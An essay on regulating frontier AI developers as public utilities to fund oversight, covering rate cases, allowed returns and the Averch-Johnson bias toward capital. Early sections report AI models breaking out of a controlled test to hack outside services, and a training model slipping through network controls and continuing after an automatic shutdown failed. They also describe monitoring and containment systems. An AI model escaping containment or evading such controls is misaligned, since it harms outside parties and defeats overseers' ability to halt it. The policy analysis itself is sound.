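# Regulated Public-Utility Monopoly as a Way to Fund Costly AI Oversight

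## What a regulated utility is, and why it might pay for AI oversight

A regulated public utility is a company that supplies an essential service, such as water, electricity or gas. The government keeps competitors out of the company's territory, and in exchange the company must serve everyone there at prices that a public regulator sets. Because customers cannot switch to a cheaper supplier, those prices can cover maintenance, spare capacity or research that a company facing competition might be tempted to skip.

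People have begun to talk about AI as a utility too. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water. Regulating AI developers as utilities could be a way to pay for AI oversight, meaning the people, tests, monitoring and power to halt that a developer maintains to check and correct its AI systems. The regulation would cover frontier developers, such as OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

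Oversight costs a lot, and most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Someone who pays for an AI coding assistant gains little from the developer's checks that the model will not break into a stranger's computers, while the stranger gains a good deal and pays nothing. A rival that skips the checks can charge less, or release sooner at the same price, and take the customer. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

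### What oversight consists of, and what it costs

Oversight comes in roughly five kinds, and each uses a different mix of labour (people's working time) and capital (equipment a firm buys and uses for years).

| Kind of oversight | Labour | Capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human review | Safety staff, outside reviewers | Very little |
| Testing before release | Test designers, "red teams" who attack the model | Chips that run the tests |
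| Monitoring | Staff on call to investigate alerts | Chips that run the monitoring systems |
| Containment | Security engineers | Isolated computers and networks |
| Power to halt | People with the authority to stop a run | Shutdown systems |

Utility regulators treat the two columns differently. They let a company earn a return on its capital, but only let it recover wages through its prices, without a profit. A utility may therefore have more to gain from buying monitoring chips than from hiring reviewers, even where the reviewers would catch more. The same chip can also fall in either column, since it is capital if the developer owns it and a running cost if the developer rents it from a cloud company.

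OpenAI gives the fullest picture of this in practice because it published a good deal after the July breach. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which it was rewriting in August 2026, human review goes through a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders. The group recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The paperwork is also growing, and different people have to write and check it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

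Monitoring, by contrast, relies mostly on machines. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that works in stages. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use increasing amounts of computing power. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system is therefore almost all capital, with a few people handling the most serious alerts.

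OpenAI put the cost of this system at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the computing used to run a model and produce outputs. Monitoring $100 of computing therefore costs about another $20, though the share varies widely by type of work. This is the most useful published figure on oversight costs from 2026, but it leaves out wages, containment and lost time. OpenAI has also not said what share of its total computing it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out, so outsiders cannot turn the percentage into a budget.

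Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that developers publish a breakdown of their computing by purpose, perhaps every two weeks, and that an outside auditor verify it. The breakdown would list safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse, separately. The proposal's percentages (4% for these classifiers, 64% for research that makes models more capable) are invented, but a regulator that wanted to include the cost of oversight in prices would need real figures of roughly this kind.

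Oversight can also cause delays, which appear in neither column of the table. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the chips stayed in use, however. After OpenAI moved its Astra model into stricter environments on August 7, the computing power allotted to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, while the allotment to other classes rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The company mainly lost time on its best model, which is harder to price than idle hardware and probably matters more in a race between labs.

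A second stoppage followed within weeks. On September 20 a model in training found a gap in the network controls and sent a question to a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave up on training that model and planned a new run. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), reports that the company kept its most capable models out of training and evaluation until October 1.

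The resulting containment rules are demanding. OpenAI now trains frontier models with no internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break through them. According to 日本時事新聞, a central "Control Room" can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Once engineers have built these systems, the costs are mostly capital costs. People still decide whether to use them. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its staff still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

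For now, investors pay for the monitoring, and OpenAI has no operating profit to cover it. The Next Web reported that, according to a spokesperson, the cost arises in internal research and OpenAI will not pass it on to customers. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from investors that Liu (2026) relayed in *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* looked at one model, GPT-5, and concluded that its gross profit over four months on the market probably did not cover what OpenAI had spent on research in the four months before its launch.

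Anthropic, whose revenue for the same quarter was above $11.5 billion, argued days before OpenAI's August announcement that its own safeguards were solid enough for it to continue without pausing. That may have been true, but a developer that slows down cannot count on its competitors to do the same. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom said that the length and robustness of OpenAI's effort would depend partly on market pressure.

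Competing developers may still pay for some oversight, but probably less than outsiders would want, and nobody can rely on the payments continuing. OpenAI spent heavily on oversight while losing money and trailing a rival, but it did so after a public breach and on terms that it can revise whenever it likes.

Developers could try to solve this among themselves. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival companies, at a staff meeting in September 2026, but that agreement may be hard to reach. Competitors who agree to slow down also risk antitrust claims. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Utility regulation instead removes the rival by law.

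### The utility bargain

The usual reason for removing the rival is natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. Joskow (2006), in *Regulation of Natural Monopolies*, states the condition as follows. Let C(q) be the cost of producing a quantity q, and let Q be the total that the market wants. One firm should serve the market when

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

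for any way of splitting Q among k firms with the same costs. The simplest case is a firm with a large fixed cost F and a small cost c for each further unit. Its average cost is F/q + c, which keeps falling as q grows.

A water company is a good example. Suppose a town's pipes, pumps and treatment plant cost $3 million a year regardless of how much water flows through them, and each home served adds $100. With 10,000 homes, one company needs $400 a year from each. If two companies each build their own system and win half the town, each has to recover $3 million from 5,000 homes, so the cost per home rises to $700. The extra $300 pays for a second system the town doesn't need.

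Whether a market is a natural monopoly depends on its size as well as on the technology. Joskow gives the example of a firm that spends 1 + q² to produce q units. Producing one unit costs 2 with a single firm and 2.5 with two firms that split the output equally. Producing two units costs 5 with one firm and 4 with two. Two firms become cheaper than one once output passes about 1.4 units. A market can therefore be a natural monopoly while it is small and stop being one as demand grows, which matters for AI because the industry is growing so fast.

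If left unregulated, the single water company could charge far more than $400. American antitrust law would do little to stop it, because merely having a monopoly is legal. So governments make a bargain with the company. It gets a franchise, the legal right to serve the town without competitors. In return, it accepts a duty to serve, which means it must connect the remote farmhouse as well as the profitable apartment block. It also accepts regulated prices, which are high enough to recover its costs and a return on its capital but, in principle, no higher. Investor-owned companies regulated this way deliver about 70% of electricity and 95% of natural gas in the United States, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025).

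If the water company opens a laboratory to test for lead, at $200,000 a year, the price per home rises from $400 to $420. In a town with open competition and shared pipes, a seller without a laboratory could still charge $400, and many customers would switch to it because they cannot taste lead. A franchise excludes such sellers, so the company can keep the laboratory as long as the regulator accepts it as a proper cost. The Bell System, the former American telephone monopoly, funded a famous research laboratory in much the same way.

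In this example, the households that pay for the lead tests also drink the water, whereas much of the benefit of AI oversight goes to people who never bought anything from the developer. Sitaraman lists reliable service, universal access, fair prices and the prevention of destructive competition among the traditional aims of utility law. The last is the closest to the worry about AI developers undercutting one another on safety. Even so, a legislature would probably have to tell the regulator explicitly that customers should bear the cost of keeping non-customers safe.

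A utility may not need to be a strict natural monopoly. Sitaraman describes the test for a utility as a matter of family resemblance, and historically the category included grain elevators, slaughterhouses and insurance companies. Some services qualified because switching suppliers was costly, or because the service grew more valuable as more people used it. AI might qualify for one of these reasons. The funding argument depends less on the legal label than on whether rivals stay out of the market.

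### Four premises

Stated in full, the proposal to fund AI oversight through a sheltered monopoly rests on four premises:

1. Shelter from competition lets a frontier developer raise its prices enough to cover oversight.
2. A regulator can make the developer spend that money on oversight.
3. The losses from monopoly are smaller than the gain from better oversight.
4. Governments can keep up the shelter in AI.

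The argument depends on all four, and any one can fail while the others hold. The next sections test each one, mostly against the record of older utilities.

The first claim looks the safest because a franchise does remove cheaper rivals, although customers can still respond to a higher price by using less. The second is a separate claim because protection from competition provides money but no reason to spend it well. A monopolist could cut its safety staff and keep the savings.

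On the third, the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group critical of monopoly, compares two Californian electricity suppliers of similar size. Investor-owned San Diego Gas & Electric raised its residential rate by 78% between 2020 and 2023, to over 45 cents per kilowatt-hour. The publicly owned Sacramento utility charged less than 17 cents. One pair of companies is weak evidence, and neither faces ordinary competition, so the comparison bears more on who owns a monopoly and how well the regulator controls it than on monopoly itself. It does show how much money can be at stake when customers cannot switch suppliers.

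History weighs against the fourth premise. Joskow observes that legal monopolies eventually face challenges from policymakers, customers or would-be competitors, and that from the 1970s governments opened many regulated industries to competition. A water company has some protection because a newcomer would have to duplicate its pipes, but an AI developer's customers can reach a rival's model over the internet, even if it is hosted in another country.

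## How a rate case turns a firm's costs into prices

A utility that wants to raise its prices to cover a new laboratory or safety team has to ask for the increase in a rate case, the proceeding in which a regulator reviews the utility's costs and sets its prices. In the United States, the regulator is usually a state public utility commission. If governments regulated a frontier AI developer in the same way, it would need a rate case to add the cost of AI oversight to its customers' prices.

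The commission works toward a single figure, the revenue requirement, which is the total that the utility may collect in a year:

revenue requirement = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating expenses are running costs such as wages. The rate base is the value of the capital on which the utility may earn a return, usually the original price of its equipment minus depreciation to date. Depreciation is the share of that price customers repay this year. The allowed return is the percentage the utility may earn on the rate base.

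A hypothetical AI provider has a franchise and owes no taxes. Its rate base is $20 billion, and its allowed return is 10%.

| Item | Amount per year |
| --- | --- |
| Operating expenses (including $1 billion for oversight staff) | $8 billion |
| Depreciation | $5 billion |
| Return (10% of $20 billion) | $2 billion |
| Revenue requirement | $15 billion |

Suppose the provider persuades the commission to let it spend another $0.5 billion a year on oversight staff. The revenue requirement rises to $15.5 billion, so prices go up by 3.3% if customers keep buying the same amount. A business that was paying $30,000 a year pays $1,000 more. All the new money goes on wages, so the provider gets 50% more oversight staff and its profit stays at $2 billion. This example shows the funding argument at its most attractive, but the outcome depends on what happens at each stage of the case and, above all,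 afterwards.

### Filing and the test year

The utility normally begins the case by filing the prices it wants and evidence about its costs. Other parties then typically have 30 to 90 days to file their own testimony, according to Netz (1998), a survey of price regulation. Joskow and Schmalensee (2024), in *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.*, list the usual participants as the commission's staff, a public consumer advocate, large customers and environmental groups. The commission issues a decision, which either side can appeal to the courts. Increasingly, the parties negotiate a settlement instead, which is quicker and cheaper.

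Most of these participants are the utility's customers or represent them. An AI safety group could join a case, as environmental groups do now, but it would be arguing for higher spending against consumer advocates whose job is to lower bills.

The commission bases its figures on a "test year", a 12-month period that stands in for the years ahead. This can be the latest full year, adjusted for known changes, or a forecast of a future year. To turn the revenue requirement into a price, the commission must also estimate how much customers will buy.

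The estimate can easily be wrong. *Rate-of-Return Regulation*, which Cornell wrote in 1980 while an official at the Federal Communications Commission, gives an example. In the 1960s, the agency made AT&T cut its evening and weekend telephone rates, and calls grew faster than expected. Because the added calls mostly used equipment that would otherwise have stood idle, revenue rose more than costs, and AT&T's actual return went up.

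AI is growing so quickly that the same error could be much larger. If the invented provider sells 10% more than the commission forecast, it collects $16.5 billion. If serving the extra demand costs it $0.5 billion, its profit rises from $2 billion to $3 billion and its return from 10% to 15%. The unplanned $1 billion would pay for doubling its oversight staff, but the provider doesn't have to spend it that way.

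### Which costs customers have to cover

Before costs go into prices, the commission checks whether they are reasonable and removes, or "disallows", those that are not. For large investments, this check is called a prudence review. According to Netz, the investment must be necessary to provide the service and cost-effective compared with the alternatives. Operating expenses are usually less contested, so the commission might well approve a reasonable budget for oversight staff.

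Reviewers can compare a company with similar ones, hire outside experts or search the accounts for expenses such as corporate jets. Regulators occasionally disallow huge sums, as in 2023, when Georgia's commission disallowed $3.3 billion of the cost of two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant. But Joskow and Schmalensee note that most disallowances are quite small, and that the company always knows more about its own costs than the regulator does. Comparison would be especially hard in AI, because a regulator of one sheltered provider might have no similar company to compare it with. In electricity distribution, about 135 American companies report their costs under the same accounting rules.

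These methods are also designed mainly to catch a company that spends too much. A commission can set service obligations and performance measures in a rate case, so it could require a certain standard of oversight. But somebody would have to work out that standard, and reviewing invoices wouldn't reveal it.

Two rules differ on whether customers pay for an investment that was sensible at the time but came to nothing. Under the "prudent investment" rule, customers repay the cost if the decision was reasonable when the company made it. Under the "used and useful" rule, they pay only for property that is serving them.

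The difference decided who lost money in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch*, a 1989 U.S. Supreme Court case. Duquesne, a Pennsylvania electricity company, had joined a venture in 1967 to build seven nuclear units. The partners cancelled four of them in 1980, after Duquesne had spent about $35 million on those four. The state commission found that Duquesne's decisions had been prudent throughout and let it recover the money over ten years. But a new state law barred utilities from charging for a plant until it was used and useful, and the Supreme Court held that this was constitutional. Duquesne's shareholders therefore bore the loss. In *Shedding Light on Duquesne*, Cudahy (1991) pointed to a footnote in which the Court suggested that a higher allowed return might compensate investors for this kind of risk.

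An abandoned training run, like the one OpenAI gave up on in September 2026, closely resembles a cancelled power plant. Suppose the invented provider spends $2 billion on a training run, then stops it for good on the advice of its oversight staff. Under the prudent investment rule, customers would repay the $2 billion if starting the run had been reasonable. Under the used and useful rule, shareholders would lose a full year's allowed return, so managers would have a strong reason to finish the model and release it despite the staff's advice.

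A regulator that wanted the provider to use its power to halt should therefore probably choose the prudent investment rule. But customers would then pay for failed runs, including some that a more careful company would never have started. Pennsylvania's law made an exception for investments needed to improve safety at existing plants. A legislature could instead write a similar exception for runs that a developer stops on safety grounds.

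### How high the return has to be

The commission next chooses the allowed return. It tries to match the utility's cost of capital, which is the return investors require to supply the money. The cost of existing debt is easy to look up, because the company has already agreed to the interest rates. The cost of equity, the return shareholders require, must be estimated, and the parties dispute the estimate.

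The US Constitution limits how low commissions can set the return. It forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and courts have long treated very low prices as a form of taking. Two cases involving West Virginia companies established the modern standard.

In *Bluefield Water Works & Improvement Company v. Public Service Commission* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state commission had allowed a small water company too low a return. The commission had valued the company's property at $460,000 and approved prices that would earn it about 6% after depreciation. The Court held that a utility is entitled to roughly what investors are earning at the same time and in the same region on other businesses with similar risks, but not to the profits of a speculative venture. The return should also be enough to maintain the utility's credit and let it raise money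 for its public duties.

The Court kept the comparison with similar risks in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944), but gave regulators far more freedom over how to reach a figure. Hope sold gas to distributors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Using 1940 as the test year, the federal commission calculated its rate base as follows:

| Step | Amount |
| --- | --- |
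| Original cost of the plant used for interstate sales | $52.0 million |
| Minus depreciation and depletion of gas reserves | $22.3 million |
| Plus working capital and other additions | $4.1 million |
| Rate base | $33.7 million (after rounding) |

The commission allowed 6.5% on this, or $2.2 million a year. Hope wanted at least 8% on a rate base of $66 million, derived from the cost of rebuilding its system at current prices, which would have given it at least $5.3 million a year. In *Bluefield* the Court had required regulators to consider such rebuilding costs, but now it upheld the commission's order without them. It judged the order by its overall result, which still let Hope run its business, attract capital and compensate its investors for their risk.

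A frontier developer would probably need a high return to match businesses with similar risks. The commission thought 6.5% was enough for Hope partly because Hope was an established company with protected markets. AI is much riskier, and investors would probably want more than the 8% that the invented provider pays for its capital. A franchise would reduce the risk only if investors believed it would last. Each additional percentage point on a rate base of $20 billion costs customers $200 million a year, a fifth of what the provider spends on oversight staff.

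Regulators often allow higher returns than investors appear to require. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) examined four decades of American electricity and gas rate cases and estimated that allowed returns on equity had been one to five percentage points above the cost of equity over the past three decades. It estimated that this excess cost consumers an average of about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion depending on the financial assumptions. Allowed returns tended to be lower in fully litigated cases, though this is only a correlation.

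The invented provider is toward the generous end of that range. Suppose half its capital is debt at 6% and half is equity on which investors require 10%. Its cost of capital is then 8%. If the regulator allows 14% on the equity, the overall return is 10%. The two-point gap costs customers $400 million a year, none of which the provider has to spend on oversight.

The *Hope* case is also somewhat relevant to whether customers should pay for benefits to outsiders. West Virginia argued that low gas prices would reduce its tax revenue, discourage conservation of its gas and hurt its coal industry. The U.S. Supreme Court found no sign that Congress had meant the commission to keep prices up for such reasons. The case for charging customers for oversight is stronger, because oversight is a real cost of running the service, whereas West Virginia wanted its gas to be valued more highly. Still, the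 ruling is a good reason for a legislature to authorise charges for oversight explicitly.

### Dividing the total among customers

Once the revenue requirement is settled, the commission decides who pays it. It divides customers into classes, such as households, shops and factories, and estimates what each class costs to serve. This can produce many price schedules. In 2024, United Illuminating, which serves parts of Connecticut, had 21 for commercial and industrial customers alone.

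Many costs do not belong to any one class of customer, so the commission has a good deal of discretion in dividing them. Much of the cost of AI oversight is shared, since a team that tests a model before release does the same work whether the eventual users are students or banks. Other oversight costs are easier to assign, because some uses need more monitoring than others, and the commission could set higher rates for them.

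Large customers may also be able to leave. Joskow points out that a factory can sometimes generate its own electricity or move production to a state with lower prices, while a household cannot. Similarly, a large company might run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. A commission that wanted to keep such customers would be tempted to shift more of the cost of oversight to everyone else.

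### What happens after the commission sets prices

Prices then stay in place until the next case, a delay known as regulatory lag that can last for years. Joskow and Schmalensee report that about a third of electric utilities had no formal rate review between 1958 and 1972, and another third had only one. Cases have become more common since 2000, and some commissions now approve plans that typically cover three to five years. Between cases, some costs, such as fuel, pass through to customers automatically, but wages traditionally do not. The company therefore keeps whatever it saves on wages and absorbs whatever extra it spends until the next case.

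Suppose the invented provider cuts its spending on oversight staff by $0.3 billion a year just after the commission sets its prices. Customers still pay $15 billion a year, which includes the cost of the staff who were cut. The provider's profit rises from $2 billion to $2.3 billion, and its return from 10% to 11.5%. If the next case is three years away, shareholders gain $0.9 billion in total.

Regulatory lag therefore rewards the provider for cutting the very thing that the higher prices were supposed to fund.

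Lag also discourages the provider from adding staff. If a new danger appears between cases and the provider spends an extra $0.5 billion a year on people to deal with it, its return falls to 7.5%, below the 8% its investors require. It can ask for a new case, but it has to bear the cost until the commission decides. AI developers can discover a serious problem within days, as OpenAI did twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, so this disincentive could matter as much as the temptation to cut.

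Lag is useful for ordinary costs. The economist Alfred Kahn argued that freezing prices for a while rewards efficient companies and penalises wasteful ones, much as competition does. If a water company finds a less expensive way to read meters, it keeps the savings for a few years, and customers benefit at the next rate case. But good and bad savings on oversight look the same in the accounts. One provider might replace 500 reviewers with software that catches more problems, while another might dismiss 500 reviewers without replacing them. Both would report lower costs, and customers might notice no difference in the service.

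The next rate case could lower future prices to reflect the smaller staff, but regulators can't always refund what customers have already overpaid. In *Hope*, the federal commission found that the company had overcharged one distributor by $3.2 million in 1940 alone, but had no authority to order a refund.

The provider would also have some control over when rate cases happen. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities tend to go longer between cases when their existing return is favourable. A provider earning 11.5% would have little reason to file soon, and it might rehire staff in time for the next test year so that the full cost went back into prices. Regulators and consumer groups can also start a case, but they would first have to notice a problem.

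Regulators can remove the incentive by adjusting prices every year to match actual costs. Alabama Power has operated under such a plan since 1982. If the invented provider did the same, a $0.3 billion cut would lower its customers' bills and leave its profit unchanged. But Joskow and Schmalensee criticise these plans because they give the company little reason to control any of its costs. A commission might do better to apply the adjustment to oversight spending alone, which would mean tracking that spending separately.

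### Staff and equipment

The invented provider also shows how much it matters that equipment earns a return and wages do not. A year of extra oversight staff costs customers exactly the $0.5 billion that the provider spends. If it buys monitoring equipment for the same amount, the equipment goes into the rate base. Assume that it lasts five years and loses a fifth of its value each year. Customers then pay the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

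| Year | Rate base at start | Depreciation | Return at 10% | Customers pay | Return above cost of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 10 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 8 |
| 3 | 300 | 100 | 30 | 130 | 6 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 120 | 4 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 2 |
| Total | | 500 | 150 | 650 | 30 |

Justice Louis Brandeis proposed this method in a 1923 opinion. When the allowed return equals the cost of capital, which is 8% here, the payments are worth exactly what the equipment cost, after accounting for the time investors wait to be paid. At an allowed return of 10%, the payments are worth about $525 million to investors at the time of purchase, $25 million more than the equipment cost, while spending on staff earns them no profit.

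This is the source of the bias toward capital that economists have long suspected in regulated companies, though the bias is fairly weak in this example. The equipment earns shareholders an extra $10 million in its first year, whereas cutting oversight staff between cases earns them $300 million a year. A regulator concerned about the quality of oversight should probably worry about regulatory lag first.

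The commission may also prefer equipment to staff, because equipment raises prices by only 1% in the first year, or $150 million, compared with 3.3% for staff. The provider also has less reason to cut equipment after a rate case, since it has already paid for it and saves little by switching it off. But the provider could move the monitoring chips to serving paying customers and keep the extra revenue until the next case.

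## The Averch-Johnson effect and the bias toward capital

*Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) introduced the standard model of a regulated company's bias toward capital. Its main result, now called the Averch-Johnson effect, is that a firm whose allowed return exceeds its cost of capital uses too much capital relative to labour.

How much this would distort an AI provider's spending on oversight depends on the size of the effect, which economists have disputed since the first tests in the 1970s.

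### The model

A company with no competitors chooses how much capital, K, and how much labour, L, to use. Labour costs w per unit, and the cost of capital is r. R is the revenue from selling whatever K and L produce. The company wants the largest possible profit, which is

R − wL − rK

The regulator limits the return on capital to s, which is above r:

(R − wL) / K ≤ s

Multiplying both sides by K and subtracting rK gives the same limit in a more revealing form:

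profit ≤ (s − r)K

The limit on profit therefore rises with the amount of capital. If the cost of capital is 8% and the allowed return is 10%, every extra $100 of capital lets the company keep up to $2 more a year beyond what its investors require. Spending an extra $100 on wages doesn't raise the limit.

To find the company's best choice, economists attach a number m, known as a multiplier, to the limit. It measures how much profit the company would gain if the regulator relaxed the limit by one dollar, and it lies between 0 and 1 whenever the limit matters. The company then maximises

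R − wL − rK − m(R − wL − sK)

Write R′(L) for the extra revenue from one more unit of labour and R′(K) for the extra revenue from one more dollar of capital. At the company's best choice, a small change in labour brings no further gain, so

(1 − m)(R′(L) − w) = 0, which gives R′(L) = w

The company hires until the last worker brings in exactly what that worker costs, as an unregulated company would. The same step for capital gives

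(1 − m)R′(K) − r + ms = 0, which gives R′(K) = r − [m/(1 − m)](s − r)

An unregulated company stops buying capital when the last dollar brings in r. The regulated company keeps buying past that point, as if capital cost less than r. The term after the minus sign is the difference between r and that lower cost.

### A worked case

Suppose that output is the square root of KL, where K is capital and L is labour, and that revenue is proportional to output to the power 0.8. Labour costs $1 a unit, the cost of capital is 8% and the allowed return is 10%. Producing a given output costs least when the firm spends equal amounts each year on capital and labour, which at 8% means $12.50 of capital for every $1 of wages.

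The regulated company chooses differently. Its revenue is proportional to K to the power 0.4 times L to the power 0.4, so R′(L) = 0.4R/L. Setting this equal to the wage of 1 gives L = 0.4R, which means that wages take 40% of revenue. The other 60% is the return on capital, and the limit sets it equal to sK, so K = 0.6R/s. Dividing K by L gives

K/L = 1.5/s

At an allowed return of 10%, the ratio is 15 instead of 12.5. The company behaves as if capital cost 6.67% a year, and its costs are 0.4% higher than necessary for its output.

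The table shows how the company responds to different limits. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the scale is arbitrary. An unregulated monopoly would earn 12% in this example, so a limit of 12% or more has no effect.

| Allowed return | Capital | Wages | Capital per $1 of wages | Profit above cost of capital | Excess cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 2,000 | 160 | 12.5 | 80 | none |
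| 11% | 2,597 | 190 | 13.6 | 78 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 3,456 | 230 | 15 | 69 | 0.4% |
| 9% | 4,741 | 284 | 16.7 | 47 | 1.0% |
| Just above 8% | 6,750 | 360 | 18.75 | almost 0 | 2.1% |

At 10%, the company wastes about $2.1 million a year by using too much capital, because this earns it $1.4 million more profit than the most it could earn within the limit using the cheapest mix of inputs.

Customers still benefit in this example, because the limit pushes the company to produce more and charge less. The price is about 9% below the monopoly price when the allowed return is 10%, and about 18% below it when the allowed return is close to 8%. But the limit doesn't always raise output. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a university teaching note, lists higher output among the conclusions that people wrongly draw from the model. It also points out that the regulated company may use less capital per worker than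 an unregulated monopoly would, since the two produce different amounts. The model implies only that the company uses more capital than it would if it produced its own output as cheaply as possible.

### Why a tighter limit makes the bias worse

The bias toward capital grows as the allowed return approaches the cost of capital, even though the extra profit on each dollar of capital shrinks. In the table, the excess cost rises from 0.4% to about 2% as the allowed return falls from 10% toward 8%.

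At an allowed return of 12%, the company earns as much as it can, so it has no reason to distort anything. As the regulator lowers the allowed return, each dollar of capital supports less profit, but the company also falls further short of the profit it wants and will do more to raise the total profit it is allowed. In the worked case, m rises from 0.4 at an allowed return of 10% to 0.67 at 9%. The imaginary discount on capital grows from 1.3 percentage points to 2, and approaches 2.7 as the allowed return nears 8%.

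If the allowed return is exactly 8%, the company earns nothing above its cost of capital whatever it does, so it has no particular reason to choose one mix of capital and labour over another or to keep its costs down. Below 8%, every new investment loses money for shareholders, and managers would presumably invest as little as their duty to serve customers allowed. A regulator therefore can't remove the bias simply by aiming for the right rate.

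Czamanski, Henderson and colleagues (1980), in *Regulation as a System of Incentives*, reached a related conclusion about managers who spend company money on their own comfort. A regulator who could detect all such waste could safely limit profits to the cost of capital, but one who can't should leave the company some profit above that level, because managers with no profit to lose have little reason to avoid waste.

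### Useless equipment and unprofitable markets

The Averch-Johnson effect is different from "gold plating", though people often use that term for it. Gold plating is spending on useless things. In the Averch-Johnson model, the extra equipment is useful, and the only inefficiency is that labour could have done the same work for less.

Suppose the monopoly in the first row of the table faces a new 10% limit on its return. It could buy $400 million of useless equipment without changing its staff, output or prices. Its return would drop from 12% to 10%, as the regulator requires, and it would keep $48 million of profit. But it could keep $69 million by using extra capital productively. Czamanski and colleagues show that, in general, a profit-seeking company in the model gains nothing from pure waste as long as more capital would still produce something.

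A milder kind of waste can survive. In *Endogenous Capital Utilization and the Averch-Johnson Effect*, Rumbos lets the company choose how hard to run its equipment and finds that it buys more equipment and runs it less. An auditor would see working machines, and the usual tests would have trouble detecting the bias. An AI provider could similarly own more monitoring chips than it needs, leave them partly idle, and claim the spare capacity is for emergencies.

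Averch and Johnson also concluded that a regulated company may enter other regulated markets even if it loses money there, and they applied this to the American telephone and telegraph industry. Suppose the company invests $100 million in a second market and earns $7 million a year, $1 million less than its cost of capital. If the regulator applies a single 10% limit on returns to the whole company, the investment lets it earn another $10 million a year. The second market supplies $7 million, and the company can raise the other $3 million from captive customers in its main market. It ends up $2 million ahead, while a more efficient rival in the second market might go out of business.

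The rival could be a company that oversight depends on. If a sheltered AI provider moved into safety testing, it could undercut the independent firms that test its models. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the provider to keep separate accounts for the two businesses.

### Joskow's objection

The model assumes a regulator who constantly monitors the company's return and holds it at the limit. Paul Joskow objected in 1974 that real commissions don't do this. According to *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (Israilevich and Kowalewski, 1987), Joskow thought commissions mainly wanted to avoid "conflict and criticism". Customers complain when their bills go up, but few care what return a utility earns while prices are steady or falling.

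In Joskow's account, a utility whose costs are falling can leave its prices alone or trim them a little, and keep whatever it earns without facing a rate case. It therefore has every reason to choose the cheapest mix of capital and labour, and the bias toward capital largely disappears. If costs are rising, the utility has to keep asking for higher prices, and the commission reviews its return each time. Joskow accepted that something like the Averch-Johnson effect could appear under those conditions.

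Israilevich and Kowalewski tested this on the seven main electric utilities in Ohio from 1965 to 1982. Until 1968, average costs were falling and the utilities rarely asked for a rate case. Requests increased slightly as costs began to rise, then sharply after the oil shock of the mid-1970s. The utilities produced electricity less efficiently in 1974–82 than in 1965–73, as Joskow would have expected. Regulation also slowed their adoption of better technology, which appeared to be an important source of inefficiency. This slowing was weaker in the later period, which Joskow's theory did not predict. With only seven companies, all facing the same commission and the same oil shock, it is hard to separate the effect of regulation from other changes in the 1970s.

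An AI provider's incentives would therefore depend largely on whether its costs were rising or falling. If computing keeps getting cheaper, the provider might go years without a rate case. It would have little reason to favour equipment, but it would keep everything it saved by cutting oversight staff between cases. If the cost of oversight rose quickly enough to force frequent cases, the provider would gain less from cutting staff, and the bias toward capital would matter more.

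### The tests of the 1970s

Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, found evidence for the effect at American power plants. A company that minimizes its costs gets the same extra output from its last dollar of capital as from its last dollar of fuel. Courville estimated both for 110 plants and, according to Czamanski and colleagues, could reject this equality at 105 of them. The last dollar of capital added less output than the last dollar of fuel. Spann (1974), in *Rate of Return Regulation and Efficiency in Production*, used a more flexible model of how electricity companies combine their inputs and also confirmed the effect.

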